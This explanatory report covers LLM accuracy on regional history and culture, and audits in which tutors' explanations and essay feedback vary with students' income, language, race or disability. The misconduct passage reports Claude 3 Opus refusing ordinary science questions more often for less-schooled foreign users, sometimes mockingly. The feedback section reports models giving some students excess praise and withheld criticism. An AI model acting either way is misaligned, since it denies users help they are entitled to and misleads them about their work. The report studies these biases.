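The best models now do very well on school history. *Lost in Historical Time?* (Trzoss, Dudzic et al., 2026) tested eight models, in Polish, on the Polish school-leaving history exams from 2023 to 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2%, while the average student scored 44.1%. These two models did about as well on Polish history as on world history, but the other six scored 2.3 to 10.8 percentage points lower on Polish history. Grok 4, for example, scored 97.6% on world history and 91.7% on Polish history.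 The models' errors often involved placing the right people or ideas in the wrong period or order, especially in Poland's communist period.

The exam provides documents, maps or pictures with every task except the essay, so it depends less on memory than the Seshat test did. The exam papers and official answers are also online and may be in the training text. *Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (2026), which compares five history tests, found that scores fall sharply as the tests move from Western to global topics, from multiple-choice to open-ended questions, and to material that models are less likely to have seen in training.

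#### Questions written from local sources

For *MSQA* (2026), Chen, Huang and colleagues had native speakers use local sources to write 1,064 short questions about history and culture in 11 languages. Each question has one answer that can be checked. The results for three of the 21 models follow.

| Model | Right | Declined to answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 2.6% | 29.6% |
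| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 1.7% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5% | 38.8% | 21.7% |

Chen and colleagues rank Claude Opus 4.7 seventh of 21 models because their main score penalises frequent refusals, but the model gave the fewest wrong answers.

These error rates are higher than they would be for ordinary questions, because the question writers were encouraged to try their questions on chatbots first, and reviewers could revise or replace the ones that models usually got right. Gemini 3.1 Pro also served as the judge. The languages are hard to compare because some sets of questions were harder than others.

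MSQA is still useful for separating a lack of training text from a lack of evidence, because every answer has a local source. The researchers found direct evidence in English for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions. A small experiment also points to training text as the cause. On the French questions, a model trained with a focus on French scored 13.1%, compared with 3.6% for a general model of the same size. The two models differ in other ways too, so this result is only suggestive.

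Most models were overconfident, and were typically right only 20% to 50% of the time when they reported more than 90% confidence. Web search helped little, adding four to five percentage points for GPT-5.2 and almost nothing for DeepSeek-V3.2. It can also introduce regional bias. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) found that LLMs draw on less local and less diverse news than search engines do.

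Popular tests of factual accuracy would miss many of these errors. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues used, and found that only 362 of its 4,326 questions (8.4%) concern the Global South. Colombia accounts for 128 of those.

A chatbot whose training data has regional gaps may still give more accurate answers than the people a student could ask. In *No Shortcuts to Culture* (2026), GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat human participants on complex questions about Indonesian culture in all 11 provinces tested. The researchers suggest that the models' training text covers the provinces more evenly than any one person's experience does.

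### How sparse text leads to a generic answer

Africa shows how gaps in training data can affect a chatbot's answers. *Alignment Debt* (2025) cites studies showing that Wikipedia's articles about places concentrate on North America and Western Europe and cover much of Africa sparsely. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) reports that African languages are also scarce in Wikipedia and in FineWeb-2, a large collection of web text, and that models performed worst on those languages. On *ListQA* (2026), a test based on Wikipedia content, models scored lowest on African and Asian topics.

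A student might ask how an Igbo family in southern Nigeria interprets a kola nut that breaks into five parts. If the model's training data contains very little about this custom but a lot about West African hospitality, the most probable words will fit the broader topic. The student then gets a fluent paragraph about welcoming guests that doesn't explain what the five parts mean.

The kola nut question comes from *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* by Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026). They based the wrong options on mistakes they expected, such as Western customs and generalisations about Africa. Llama 3.3 70B chose the right option 99.0% of the time in English but only 46.1% in Igbo. When the models had to explain customs in their own words, native speakers found severe gaps in their knowledge even in English, so the multiple-choice scores made the models look better than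 they were. The models tested are older or smaller than today's best. Companies rarely disclose their training text, so the link between sparse text and poor answers remains an inference.

### One-sided accounts

A model can also give a biased answer about a well-documented subject if most of the text it draws on takes one side. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) reports that answers on complex topics differed predictably depending on whether the question was in Romanian, Hungarian or Russian. An answer can be biased in what it emphasises or leaves out even if every fact in it is correct. Answers also varied when the same question was repeated in the same language, even with the best models, so a student who compares one answer in each language may be seeing chance differences.

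The language of a question can also affect whether facts are missing from the answer. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) tested about 80 models, including GPT-5.4, and found that nearly all had better access to local knowledge when asked in the local language. Their greater general skill in English often hid this advantage. Asking in both languages is therefore worth trying, although Llama 3.3's results in Igbo show that the answers can be very poor when a model is weak in the local language.

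The wording of an essay title can also make an answer one-sided. Some topics in the Polish exam called for arguing against the stated thesis, and GPT-5.4 failed to do so in 66.7% of attempts. Under the examiners' marking scheme, essays that took the wrong side still averaged 14.68 out of 15, compared with 14.69 for those that took the right one.

### Writing suggestions and Western style

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested whether an LLM changes how people write about their own culture. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans online who had each lived in one country all their lives, and randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to receive suggestions from GPT-4o.

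Everyone wrote four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. When participants with AI paused, GPT-4o suggested up to ten words in grey, which they could accept or ignore.

The suggestions made Indian and American texts more alike. Their average similarity, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.48 to 0.54. The researchers also trained a program to guess the writer's country. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% without suggestions to 83.5% with them, so most of the difference between the two groups remained. The emails changed much more. Accuracy on them fell from 82.9% to 60%, only slightly better than the 55% or so that always guessing the larger group would give.

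To find the direction of the change, the researchers compared texts written with AI in one country with texts written without it in the other. AI suggestions moved Indian writing towards unassisted American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing towards unassisted Indian writing by 0.12, both small effects. Indians also relied on the suggestions more, which may explain part of the difference. GPT-4o supplied about 53% of their text, compared with 42% for Americans. The similarity results are less certain than they appear, because the statistical tests treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent when only 118 people wrote them.

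The loss of detail is easier to see in the texts themselves. One participant writing without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps at Diwali. A text written with AI also mentioned lamps and fireworks, but focused on family gatherings, gifts, happiness and warmth. Biryani "in Malabar style" with lemon pickle became "rich flavors and spices". None of this is false, so fact-checking would not reveal the change.

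There is less evidence that the suggestions changed what people chose to write about. GPT-4o's first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, but 13.9% of Indians with AI wrote about Christmas, compared with 12.5% of those without it. Its first suggestion for a food was always pizza or sushi. Three Indians with AI chose sushi and none without it did, too few to show a shift in preferences.

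The experiment tested suggestions that appear mid-sentence, so a chatbot's comments on a finished draft could have a larger or smaller effect. Students can also tell a chatbot to keep local terms and details, whereas the participants could not give GPT-4o instructions.

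## Explanations that change with the student's background

Gaps in training text affect everyone who asks about a subject, but a chatbot can also treat students differently when they ask the same question if its prompt describes them. Two paired-prompt audits from 2026 tested this with mathematics and science problems. One measured how difficult the explanations were, and the other how well the models tutored over a whole conversation.

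### How the first audit measured difficulty

In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 2.5-32B descriptions of 100 Indian and 100 American students. All the descriptions covered income, college, location, gender and disability. The Indian ones also covered caste, school board and medium of instruction, meaning whether the student was taught in English or in a regional language such as Hindi. The American ones also covered race and type of school. One American student was described as "Black from Ivy League from Rural area Public school Male low-income". The descriptions contained no marks or earlier answers, so the models had no direct evidence of what a student knew.

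The first measure is the difficulty level the model chose. The model received five worked problems in shuffled order, ranging from level 1 (easiest) to level 5, and picked the one that best suited the student. It played the student's teacher in half of the trials and the student in the other half.

The second measure is the reading grade level of explanations that the model wrote itself. For every student, each model explained 21 mathematics problems and 50 problems from India's engineering entrance exam. The researchers averaged three readability formulas, which estimate how many years of American schooling a reader needs. The best known is Flesch-Kincaid:

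grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Suppose a chatbot explains one fact about a circuit in two styles:

- Short sentences: "The lamp and the capacitor are in series. So they carry the same current."
- One long sentence: "The lamp and the capacitor carry the same current because they are in series."

Each version has 14 words. The first has two sentences and 20 syllables, and the second has one sentence and 21 syllables.

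Short: 0.39 × 14/2 + 11.8 × 20/14 − 15.59 ≈ 4.0

Long: 0.39 × 14/1 + 11.8 × 21/14 − 15.59 ≈ 7.6

The long version's reading grade is 3.6 higher, although the physics is identical, so a lower grade may mean only that the sentences are shorter. A lower difficulty level is more worrying because the student gets easier mathematics.

### Income, language and elite colleges

Income had the most consistent effect. In both countries, all four models gave high-income students more complex explanations than low-income students. The effect sizes ranged from d = 0.21 to d = 0.81, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. In a random pair of explanations, one for a high-income student and one for a low-income student, the high-income student's would be more complex about 56% of the time at d = 0.21 and 72% at d = 0.81, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

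The 0.81 comes from Qwen choosing a difficulty level while playing an Indian student. When the models wrote their own explanations of the same mathematics problems for Indian students, the largest income effect was 0.42, from GPT-4o. Differences in reading grade could be small. On the entrance-exam problems, GPT-4o-mini's explanations averaged grade 11.11 for high-income Indian students and 10.68 for low-income ones, a gap of 0.43 grades. For American students, the gap was 0.61. Dividing the Indian gap by its effect size (0.43 / 0.21) gives a standard deviation of about two grades, so individual explanations varied far more than the averages for the two income groups.

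The audit's headline figure is much larger, a gap of 2.55 grade levels between the most privileged and the most marginalised students. This compares the two extremes, and some of the gap may be due to chance if the researchers chose the profiles after seeing the scores. They report a slightly larger gap among students at the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), the country's most prestigious engineering colleges, where those schooled in Hindi or a regional language got explanations 2.62 to 2.64 grades simpler than those schooled in English. Yet the average effect of the language of instruction was modest (d = 0.14 to 0.26), and for GPT-4o it was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

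The gap within elite colleges is harder to defend than the gap between colleges, because a model might reasonably treat admission to an IIT as evidence of mathematical ability, and everyone there got in through the same highly competitive exam. Low- and middle-income IIT students from marginalised castes still got explanations about 0.9 grades simpler than high-income IIT students from privileged castes. In the American profiles, low-income rural students at Ivy League universities got simpler explanations than high-income urban students at community colleges, by up to 1.04 grades for Hispanic and Black students.

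Income probably accounts for more of these gaps than caste or race does. On their own, caste and race mostly had no significant effect, and on the entrance-exam problems GPT-4o-mini's average was practically the same for General category and Scheduled Caste students (d = 0.00). There were exceptions, such as GPT-4o giving simpler mathematics explanations to students described as partly Hispanic than to white students (d = 0.31).

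Disability had a large effect in some models. GPT-4o-mini's explanations of the entrance-exam problems averaged a grade level of 11.33 for American students without a disability and 10.57 for those with one. GPT-OSS 20B instead gave disabled students more complex explanations. The type or severity of the disability was never stated, and most disabilities don't affect how someone should learn about electric circuits.

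Gupta and colleagues also argue that disadvantages amplify one another, so that their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. Part of their evidence is that the variance in reading grade rose from 3.77 to 5.31 as they added characteristics to the description one by one. But variance would also rise if the separate effects simply added up, so this result doesn't establish amplification.

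### Tutors that know one fact about the student

*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) looked at the teaching, instead of the wording, of five LLM tutors: GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and TutorRL-7B, a version of Qwen further trained for teaching. Each tutor helped a simulated student with school problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry for up to ten turns.

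The tutor's prompt stated one fact about the student, such as "This is a Grade 9 female student taking a math class." Other versions stated whether the student was native-born or an immigrant, whether their first language was English, or whether their family was low-income, middle-class or high-income. The same model, Llama 3.1 8B, always played the student, with instructions to act struggling and unmotivated. The student model's prompt did not mention the stated fact, so any consistent difference between the conversations should come from the tutor.

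Another LLM scored the tutor's turns on five behaviours:

- recognising the student's mistake
- keeping back the answer
- breaking the problem into steps
- giving the student something specific to do next
- softening corrections

It agreed well with three human annotators on 180 turns, with agreement scores from 0.79 to 1.00 depending on the behaviour.

#### What r measures

The test compares pairs of conversations about the same question, so differences in difficulty between questions cancel out. Suppose a tutor's scores for girls minus its scores for boys on five questions are +0.5, +0.3, +0.1, −0.4 and −0.2. The researchers rank these differences by size, ignoring the sign, from 1 for the smallest to 5 for the largest. The positive differences have ranks 5, 3 and 1, which add up to 9. The negative ones have ranks 4 and 2, which add up to 6. The effect size is

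r = (9 − 6) / (9 + 6) = 0.2

An r of 0 means the differences balance out, while +1 or −1 means every difference favours the same group. Zhao and colleagues treat an r of at least 0.10 in either direction as large enough to matter in practice. At 0.10, one group has 55% of the total rank and the other has 45%.

This measure shows how consistently a tutor favours one group, but gives little indication of how much. A tutor that did slightly better for girls on every question would score r = 1. Most of the published figures also average the size of r without its sign, so they don't show which group benefited.

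#### Which cues and behaviours had the largest gaps

The three largest averages were all in physics. DeepSeek averaged 0.281 for first language and 0.216 for immigration, and GPT-5-mini averaged 0.206 for first language. Zhao and colleagues conclude that language and immigration produce larger gaps than gender and family income. Their figures support this for language, which averages 0.120 across all tutors and subjects. But immigration averages 0.097, which is more than gender (0.084) and slightly less than family income (0.102). The conclusion about immigration therefore depends on a few large gaps, mostly DeepSeek's.

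The affected behaviours varied by subject. In mathematics, the gaps were largest in giving the student something to do next (up to 0.169), recognising mistakes (up to 0.165) and breaking the problem into steps (up to 0.144), while softened corrections differed little. In physics and chemistry, the gap in softened corrections exceeded 0.10 for every tutor and reached 0.294. The gap in recognising mistakes reached 0.300 in physics. Recognising mistakes probably matters most for learning, because a tutor that overlooks an error leaves the student believing it.

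A chatbot could also favour one group in some respects and another group in others within the same set of conversations. In physics, DeepSeek recognised mistakes more consistently for one language group (r = 0.632 in magnitude, 95% confidence interval 0.352 to 0.912) but did more to break problems into steps for the other (0.233).

Some of the smaller gaps may be chance. The averages ignore the sign of r, so they would be positive even for a tutor with no bias. If a tutor treated two groups alike, r would still average about 0.075 in size when the groups' results differed on 150 questions, and about 0.13, above the 0.10 threshold, when they differed on only 50. GPT-5-mini's gaps are the least certain because its cost limited it to 150 questions each in physics and chemistry, while the other tutors worked on 500.

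#### What names alone did

In another version, the tutor received only the student's name: Michael, Jessica, Wei or Ji-Yoon. The average gap was 0.142 in physics but only about 0.07 in mathematics and chemistry. For most tutors, the gap was largest when the two names differed in both gender and ethnicity. Llama 3.1 8B, which was least affected by direct statements about the student, had the largest gap with names, 0.205 in physics.

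Because only one name represents each combination of gender and ethnicity, a difference between the tutoring given to Michael and Wei might reflect those two names more than the groups they represent. Comparing Michael with another Western male name would show how much the tutoring changes when the name changes but the group stays the same.

A much larger test suggests that names often matter little. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 with three lists of 200 names. The models gave almost identical average answers for names associated with Black and white Americans. However, the questions asked for health, salary and legal advice in one word or one number, so the answers could vary far less than in a tutoring conversation.

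#### Why more capable tutors were not fairer

The table averages each tutor's published gaps over the 12 combinations of three subjects and four characteristics.

| Tutor | Average size of r | Combinations at 0.10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.067 | 1 of 12 |
| TutorRL-7B | 0.095 | 6 of 12 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.113 | 7 of 12 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.115 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.115 | 6 of 12 |

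Zhao and colleagues describe Llama 3.1 8B as the weakest tutor, but it was the most consistent when given a student's background. DeepSeek, which is almost nine times its size, had larger gaps.

The experiment doesn't show the cause, but making a tutor more capable doesn't necessarily make it fairer. Developers train a tutor to do well on average, and its average can improve while it helps one group more than another. A more capable model may also make more use of every detail in its prompt, including details that shouldn't affect its answer.

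TutorRL is Qwen with extra training in teaching, so comparing the two is the closest thing to a direct test of what that training does. In physics, the training reduced the gap in softened corrections from 0.294 to 0.163 but increased the gap in recognising mistakes from 0.150 to 0.212. The gap between language groups grew in all three subjects. Zhao and colleagues say the training redistributed bias instead of removing it, although the overall average fell slightly, from 0.113 to 0.095.

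The measure may also make capable tutors look worse. If a good tutor softens almost every correction, the two groups' scores will be equal on most questions. r then depends on the few questions where they differ, which makes it unstable even though nearly every student was treated well. Reporting the plain difference in rates beside r would show whether this happened.

### Does the student's background also affect accuracy?

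Neither reading grade nor teaching style shows whether an explanation is correct. Gupta and colleagues print two of Qwen's replies to the same entrance-exam problem, about a lamp and a capacitor connected in series to a 200-volt alternating supply. The reply for a high-income IIT student from a big city scored grade 18.66, and the reply for a disabled, low-income rural student at a state college scored 8.42. Both replies contain the same physics mistake. Qwen subtracted the lamp's 100 volts from 200 to get 100 volts across the capacitor. With alternating current, the two voltages peak at different times, so the correct value is

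√(200² − 100²) ≈ 173 volts

The more complex reply was therefore no more accurate at this step, although it reached the correct final answer, 60 degrees. The simpler reply used most of its 512-token limit on basic concepts, so in this example the student who got simpler wording also got less of the solution. The complex reply opened with long sentences about the student's prestigious education, which would have raised its reading grade without adding physics content.

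Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) measured accuracy directly in an earlier study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, using versions of GPT-4 and Claude from January and February 2024. They put a short biography of the user before each of 1,000 multiple-choice science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. The table shows the percentage of science questions each model got right in one comparison, where the biographies differed in schooling and country but were otherwise very similar.

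| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, more schooling | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| American, less schooling | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, more schooling | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| Iranian, less schooling | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

Claude's results show how two disadvantages can amplify each other. Less schooling lowered its score by 2.4 percentage points for the American user and by 25.5 for the Iranian user. With a different set of biographies, Claude scored about 80% for Iranians with little schooling, 84% for Chinese users and 92% for Americans, so the pattern held but the drop was smaller.

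Of the other two models, GPT-4 barely changed in this comparison, though it lost two to three points for users with little schooling in the second set. Llama 3 did badly with every biography in the table and worse for the educated American than for the less educated one, so here it seems to have had trouble with the added text itself. MIT News' summary of the research, *Study*, says accuracy dropped significantly for all three models on both sets of questions. In the study's main test, however, GPT-4's drop on science questions for less educated users was not statistically significant.

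All three models were also significantly less accurate on the questions about misconceptions when users' biographies contained non-native English. Accuracy dropped most for users with both little schooling and weak English.

Some of Claude's lost accuracy came from refusals. It declined to answer 10.9% of questions from foreign users with little schooling, compared with 3.6% when it had no user biography. When asked, with no biography, which type of bomb releases a much larger share of its energy as heat, Claude correctly answered nuclear bombs. When the user was described as a Russian villager with little schooling, it declined to discuss weapons and suggested talking about fishing or folk music.

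When the researchers examined refusals, they found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's responses to less educated users. In some of the printed examples, Claude wrote in broken English and referred to "my village", as if it were the user. It may have treated the user's biography as a character to play. If so, the replies reflect a misreading of the prompt more than a judgement about the user, but they would be just as useless and insulting to a student who had introduced himself that way.

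The biographies were often exaggerated. GPT-4 wrote many of them, including one for a Texan who says he "didn't get much schoolin'". Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that LLMs tend to caricature the people they imitate, but found no systematic difference between results from real and generated biographies. All three models are also more than two years old, so the percentages are poor estimates for current chatbots. The study is still important because it found that a description of the user can affect whether an answer is right, as well as its wording.

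### Is a simpler explanation worse teaching?

Good teachers adapt their explanations, and simpler wording can be an improvement. Gupta and colleagues accept that simpler English may help students who know less English, and they don't claim that any level is best. Neither they nor Zhao and colleagues measured whether anyone learned less.

The prompt also encouraged the differences. Gupta and colleagues asked the models for an explanation "suitable for this student's background and learning level", but supplied only a background. A model following this instruction had to infer the student's level from income, caste and other background details. The results are strong evidence of how models make that inference, but weaker evidence of what happens when a student simply pastes in a problem.

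Some of these characteristics are better evidence than others. Schooling in Hindi is some evidence about a student's English, but weak evidence if the student is already studying engineering and writing to the chatbot in English. Family income is almost no evidence of whether a student understands phase angles, especially for a student known to have got into an IIT. In both cases the model could ask what the student already knows, which takes one extra message and leads to a far better answer than guessing from group averages.

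Underestimating a student's level is also harder to correct than overestimating it. Students will notice when an explanation is too difficult and can ask for a simpler one, but if it is too easy, they may never find out that a fuller version exists. The harm could build up over a course if the chatbot keeps choosing easier problems or leaving out the harder steps.

Teachers can make the same mistake. Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite research that found bias in how American teachers perceive the intelligence of students who are not native English speakers. A chatbot with this bias could repeat it in millions of conversations, and students could not avoid it by changing classes.

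A fairer test of personalisation would separate wording from content, for example by having subject experts check whether the simpler explanations covered the same ideas and steps as the complex ones. Shorter sentences would be harmless and possibly helpful if the content was the same, but students would be taught less if steps were missing, as they were in one of Qwen's circuit explanations, written within a length limit. Gupta and colleagues recommend that educational tools let students choose between explanations at several levels, which would work in either case.

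### How a chatbot could learn a student's background

Few students would mention their caste or their parents' income when asking about algebra, so the effects in both audits are probably larger than in most ordinary chats. But a chatbot may have such details even when the question leaves them out. ChatGPT can store facts about a user from earlier conversations, and an LLM tutor's hidden instructions could include a profile from the school.

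*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) compared the usual tests, in which a model knows nothing about the user, with the answers 800 real users got to the same questions in ChatGPT and Gemini. The answers users got varied more than those in the usual tests. The study found that information from outside the current question can change the answer, though it did not focus on bias in tutoring.

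*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) found that five LLMs also changed their recommendations in response to indirect cues about users who had never stated their identity. Removing the matching signal inside the model could often suppress a cue's influence more effectively than telling the model to ignore demographics. Students can only tell the model, so asking a chatbot to disregard their background may help but is not reliable.

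Differences in a chatbot's answers depend heavily on how a user's race is signalled. In the advice experiment by Tonneau and colleagues, names and earlier conversations made almost no difference between Black and white users on average, but writing in African American Vernacular English or stating race outright often did. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues led to more favourable answers for Black users and others to less favourable ones. An audit that uses only names could therefore miss a bias that appears when students write in their own dialect, while one that uses only explicit labels could exaggerate the bias that most students meet.

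A student can avoid much of this by telling the chatbot what they already know instead of describing their background. "I can solve quadratic equations but haven't used complex numbers" gives the model a sound basis for choosing a level. The student can then ask for a more advanced version to check whether the first explanation left something out.

### Simulated students and real ones

EduFair-Bench used a simulated student, so it could repeat the same lesson many times with only one detail changed, without giving any real student worse tutoring. But the simulated student may not behave much like a real one.

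Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, compared simulated replies with those of real pupils in about 2,000 mathematics tutoring chats from Eedi, the platform used in the UK trial of LearnLM. When given simple instructions to act like a student, GPT-4.1 made the same kind of move as the real pupil, such as offering an answer, in 50% of turns. When the real pupil made an error, GPT-4.1 made the same one only 2% of the time. Training a small model on real conversations raised these figures to 67% and 8% at best in the basic version. Matching one pupil's exact error is a demanding standard, since another real pupil might have made a different one, but 2% is low enough to doubt that the simulated mistakes resemble real ones.

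Simulated students are also too cooperative. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) cites research in which they rarely showed frustration and accepted a tutor's feedback without resistance. Zhao and colleagues told theirs to give up easily and ask for the answer. This should make them less cooperative, but it may have turned them into caricatures of weak students. Another review, *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), warns that unrealistic simulated students can make tailoring lessons to a student's profile look more beneficial than it is.

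These weaknesses matter less when comparing groups than when estimating how well a tutor teaches. The student's instructions were the same for both groups, so an unrealistic student can't by itself explain why a tutor consistently favoured one of them. But it can change the size of the gap, because each reply depends on the one before. A real student who finds a correction blunt might stop asking questions, which would widen the gap, or ask the tutor to explain again, which would narrow it.

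Zhao and colleagues gave the student one gender and told the tutor either the same gender or the opposite one. In 11 of 15 combinations of tutor and subject, the gaps in teaching were larger when the genders didn't match. For GPT-5-mini in physics, the average gap rose from 0.165 to 0.290. What the tutor is told seems to matter, even when it contradicts the student's own prompt. The test covered only gender, so it doesn't show how real students would respond to the larger gaps linked to their first language.

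## Writing feedback that changes with the student's race, gender or disability

A weak essay may have thirty faults, and whoever comments on it has to choose which few to mention and how much praise to add. A chatbot therefore has more room to treat students unequally when it comments on an essay than when it explains physics. If its choices depend on the student's race or disability, two students with the same draft will learn to fix different things.

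In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) tested at Stanford University whether chatbot feedback changes with a student's race, gender or disability. They used 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. Half were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that the "Face on Mars" is a natural landform. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B each commented on passages of every essay in the role of a middle-school English teacher. In the basic prompt, the researchers asked for comments that would "best address the student's needs" but gave no information about the student.

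The researchers then ran each essay again with one extra sentence, such as "The student is Black / African American." They used 12 of these labels, covering race, gender, achievement, motivation, learning disability and English language learner (ELL) status, the US term for students still learning English. Including the basic prompt, there were 13 versions of each request and 31,200 sets of comments (600 × 13 × 4).

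### How the researchers found the words that changed

Tan and colleagues pooled the comments for each label and looked for words that were unusually common in them. They compared comments for Black, Hispanic and Asian students with those for white students, girls with boys, low-achieving students with high-achieving ones, and unmotivated students with motivated ones. They compared comments for ELL and disabled students with those from the basic prompt.

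Suppose, as an invented example, that "grammar" appears 300 times in 100,000 words of feedback with a label and 100 times in 100,000 words without it. The log-odds ratio is

ln[(300 / 99,700) / (100 / 99,900)] ≈ 1.10

Dividing by the standard error gives a z-score, which shows how clearly the difference stands out from chance:

z ≈ 1.10 / √(1/300 + 1/100) ≈ 9.5

If the word had appeared only six times in one group and twice in the other, the ratio would be about the same, but z would be only about 1.3. The researchers kept words with a z above 1.96 or below −1.96. A word with no real difference between the groups would pass one of those cutoffs by chance about 5% of the time. Their version of the formula also uses each word's overall frequency to make the estimates for rare words more stable.

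A 5% threshold produces many false alarms when testing thousands of words, so the researchers also required each word to appear at least 30 times and to differ significantly in more than one model. They removed words about the essay topics, such as "alien", and merged near-synonyms. The 20 highest-scoring words became the label's list.

### Measuring the size of the change

Their second measure is the share of words in the feedback that come from a label's list, ignoring topic words and very common words such as "the". With the basic prompt, 4.911% of words came from the ELL list, which includes "spelling", "vocabulary" and "tense". Adding the ELL label raised this by 3.829 percentage points:

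4.911 + 3.829 = 8.740

3.829 / 4.911 ≈ 0.78

The share therefore rose by 78%, from about one word in 20 to one in 11. The table gives the same calculation for all eight lists.

| Label | Share with the basic prompt | Share with the label | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.0% | 2.9% | 180% |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | 3.7% | 118% |
| Learning disability | 3.3% | 6.6% | 102% |
| English language learner | 4.9% | 8.7% | 78% |
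| Unmotivated | 5.8% | 10.1% | 73% |
| Asian | 2.4% | 3.9% | 59% |
| Low-achieving | 10.6% | 13.0% | 22% |
| Female | 6.1% | 6.7% | 9% |

The 180% increase for Black students is proportionally the largest, but it starts from a very small share. It amounts to fewer than two extra words in every hundred, about half the increase for ELL students.

Part of any increase also comes from the method, because the researchers chose words that were common in the feedback under each label and then counted them in that same feedback. The z-scores are better evidence that the feedback changed, while the shares show roughly how much. Choosing the words from half the essays and counting them in the other half would have given a more accurate estimate.

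The label "White" also raised the share of words from the list for Black students, by 34%. Mentioning any race seems to make words about identity more likely. It is therefore fairer to compare the two labels, and the share was still about twice as high for students labeled Black (2.9%) as for those labeled white (1.4%).

### Praise for some students, corrections for others

When the student had no label, GPT-4o gave comments such as "Consider adding more specific examples or evidence to strengthen this claim." When the student was labeled an English language learner (ELL), comments such as "The correct spelling is 'technology'", from GPT-3.5-turbo, became more typical. The words "evidence", "argument", "reasoning" and "counterargument" all became less common, so grammar and spelling corrections seem to have replaced comments on the argument.

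Feedback for Black students had more praise and fewer corrections than feedback for white students. "Great", "excellent" and "powerful" were more common, while "evidence", "claim", "unclear" and "should" were less common. One student received this comment from GPT-4o: "Your personal story is powerful!" White students were more likely to receive comments like "Try to avoid vague statements like this", from Llama 3.3 70B, which is less pleasant but gives the student something to fix.

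Some comments used overt stereotypes. GPT-4o suggested "family responsibilities" as an example for a Hispanic student's essay, and told an Asian student to capitalise "I" in order "to show self-respect and attention to detail". Feedback to girls was more affectionate. Llama 3.1 8B wrote "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!", and GPT-3.5-turbo used the phrase "girls like us". For students with a learning disability, the models often asked for shorter, easier sentences and used "we" and "let's".

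These quotations illustrate the word counts and are not matched pairs. *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing When It Knows Their Race* (Sparks, 2026), an Education Week article, contrasts a comment to a high achiever with corrections to a struggling writer as if only the student's label differed. In the original study, the comment comes from Llama 3.3 70B and the corrections from GPT-4o.

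Tan and colleagues describe two related biases. Positive feedback bias is too much praise and too little criticism, and feedback withholding bias is leaving out criticism that would help. They also conclude that the models assumed Black, Hispanic, Asian and ELL students had limited English. Their word lists support this for ELL and Hispanic students but not for Black students, who received feedback containing "spelling", "grammar" and "correct" less often than white students did. The evidence suggests that Black students received fewer corrections of every kind.

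### Is it wrong to adapt feedback to a label?

A teacher might reasonably spend more time on grammar with a student who is learning English. The Hechinger Report notes that many educators think acknowledging students' identities can increase their engagement, and encouragement can build confidence. Tan and colleagues accept that adapting feedback can be better than ignoring who the student is.

The essay itself is much better evidence of what the writer needs than a label describing the student. A misspelled word or a weak argument is the same problem whoever wrote it. Yet the labels often affected the models' word choice about ten times as much as the essay's actual score or the writer's real background did. *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback* (Tan, 2026) contrasts this with a teacher who knows the student and decides case by case, whereas the models applied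 the same pattern to everyone with the same label.

The prompt is partly to blame, as in the audit of reading levels by Gupta and colleagues. It instructed the models to address the student's needs, and the only information they had was the essay and the label.

Feedback can also be poor when the prompt has no label. With the basic prompt, 10.6% of the words came from the low-achieving list, which includes "unclear", "error" and "proofread". The share was 13.0% for students labelled low achievers and 6.4% for those labelled high achievers, so the feedback for an unlabelled student was closer to that for a low achiever. Tan told The Hechinger Report that this default feedback was rather discouraging and focused on corrections.

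### How well the results apply to students using chatbots

Few students would state their race when asking for comments on an essay, but they may well write "English is my second language" or "I'm dyslexic", hoping for more useful help. The experiment is therefore most realistic for the ELL and learning disability labels, which produced two of the three largest increases in percentage points.

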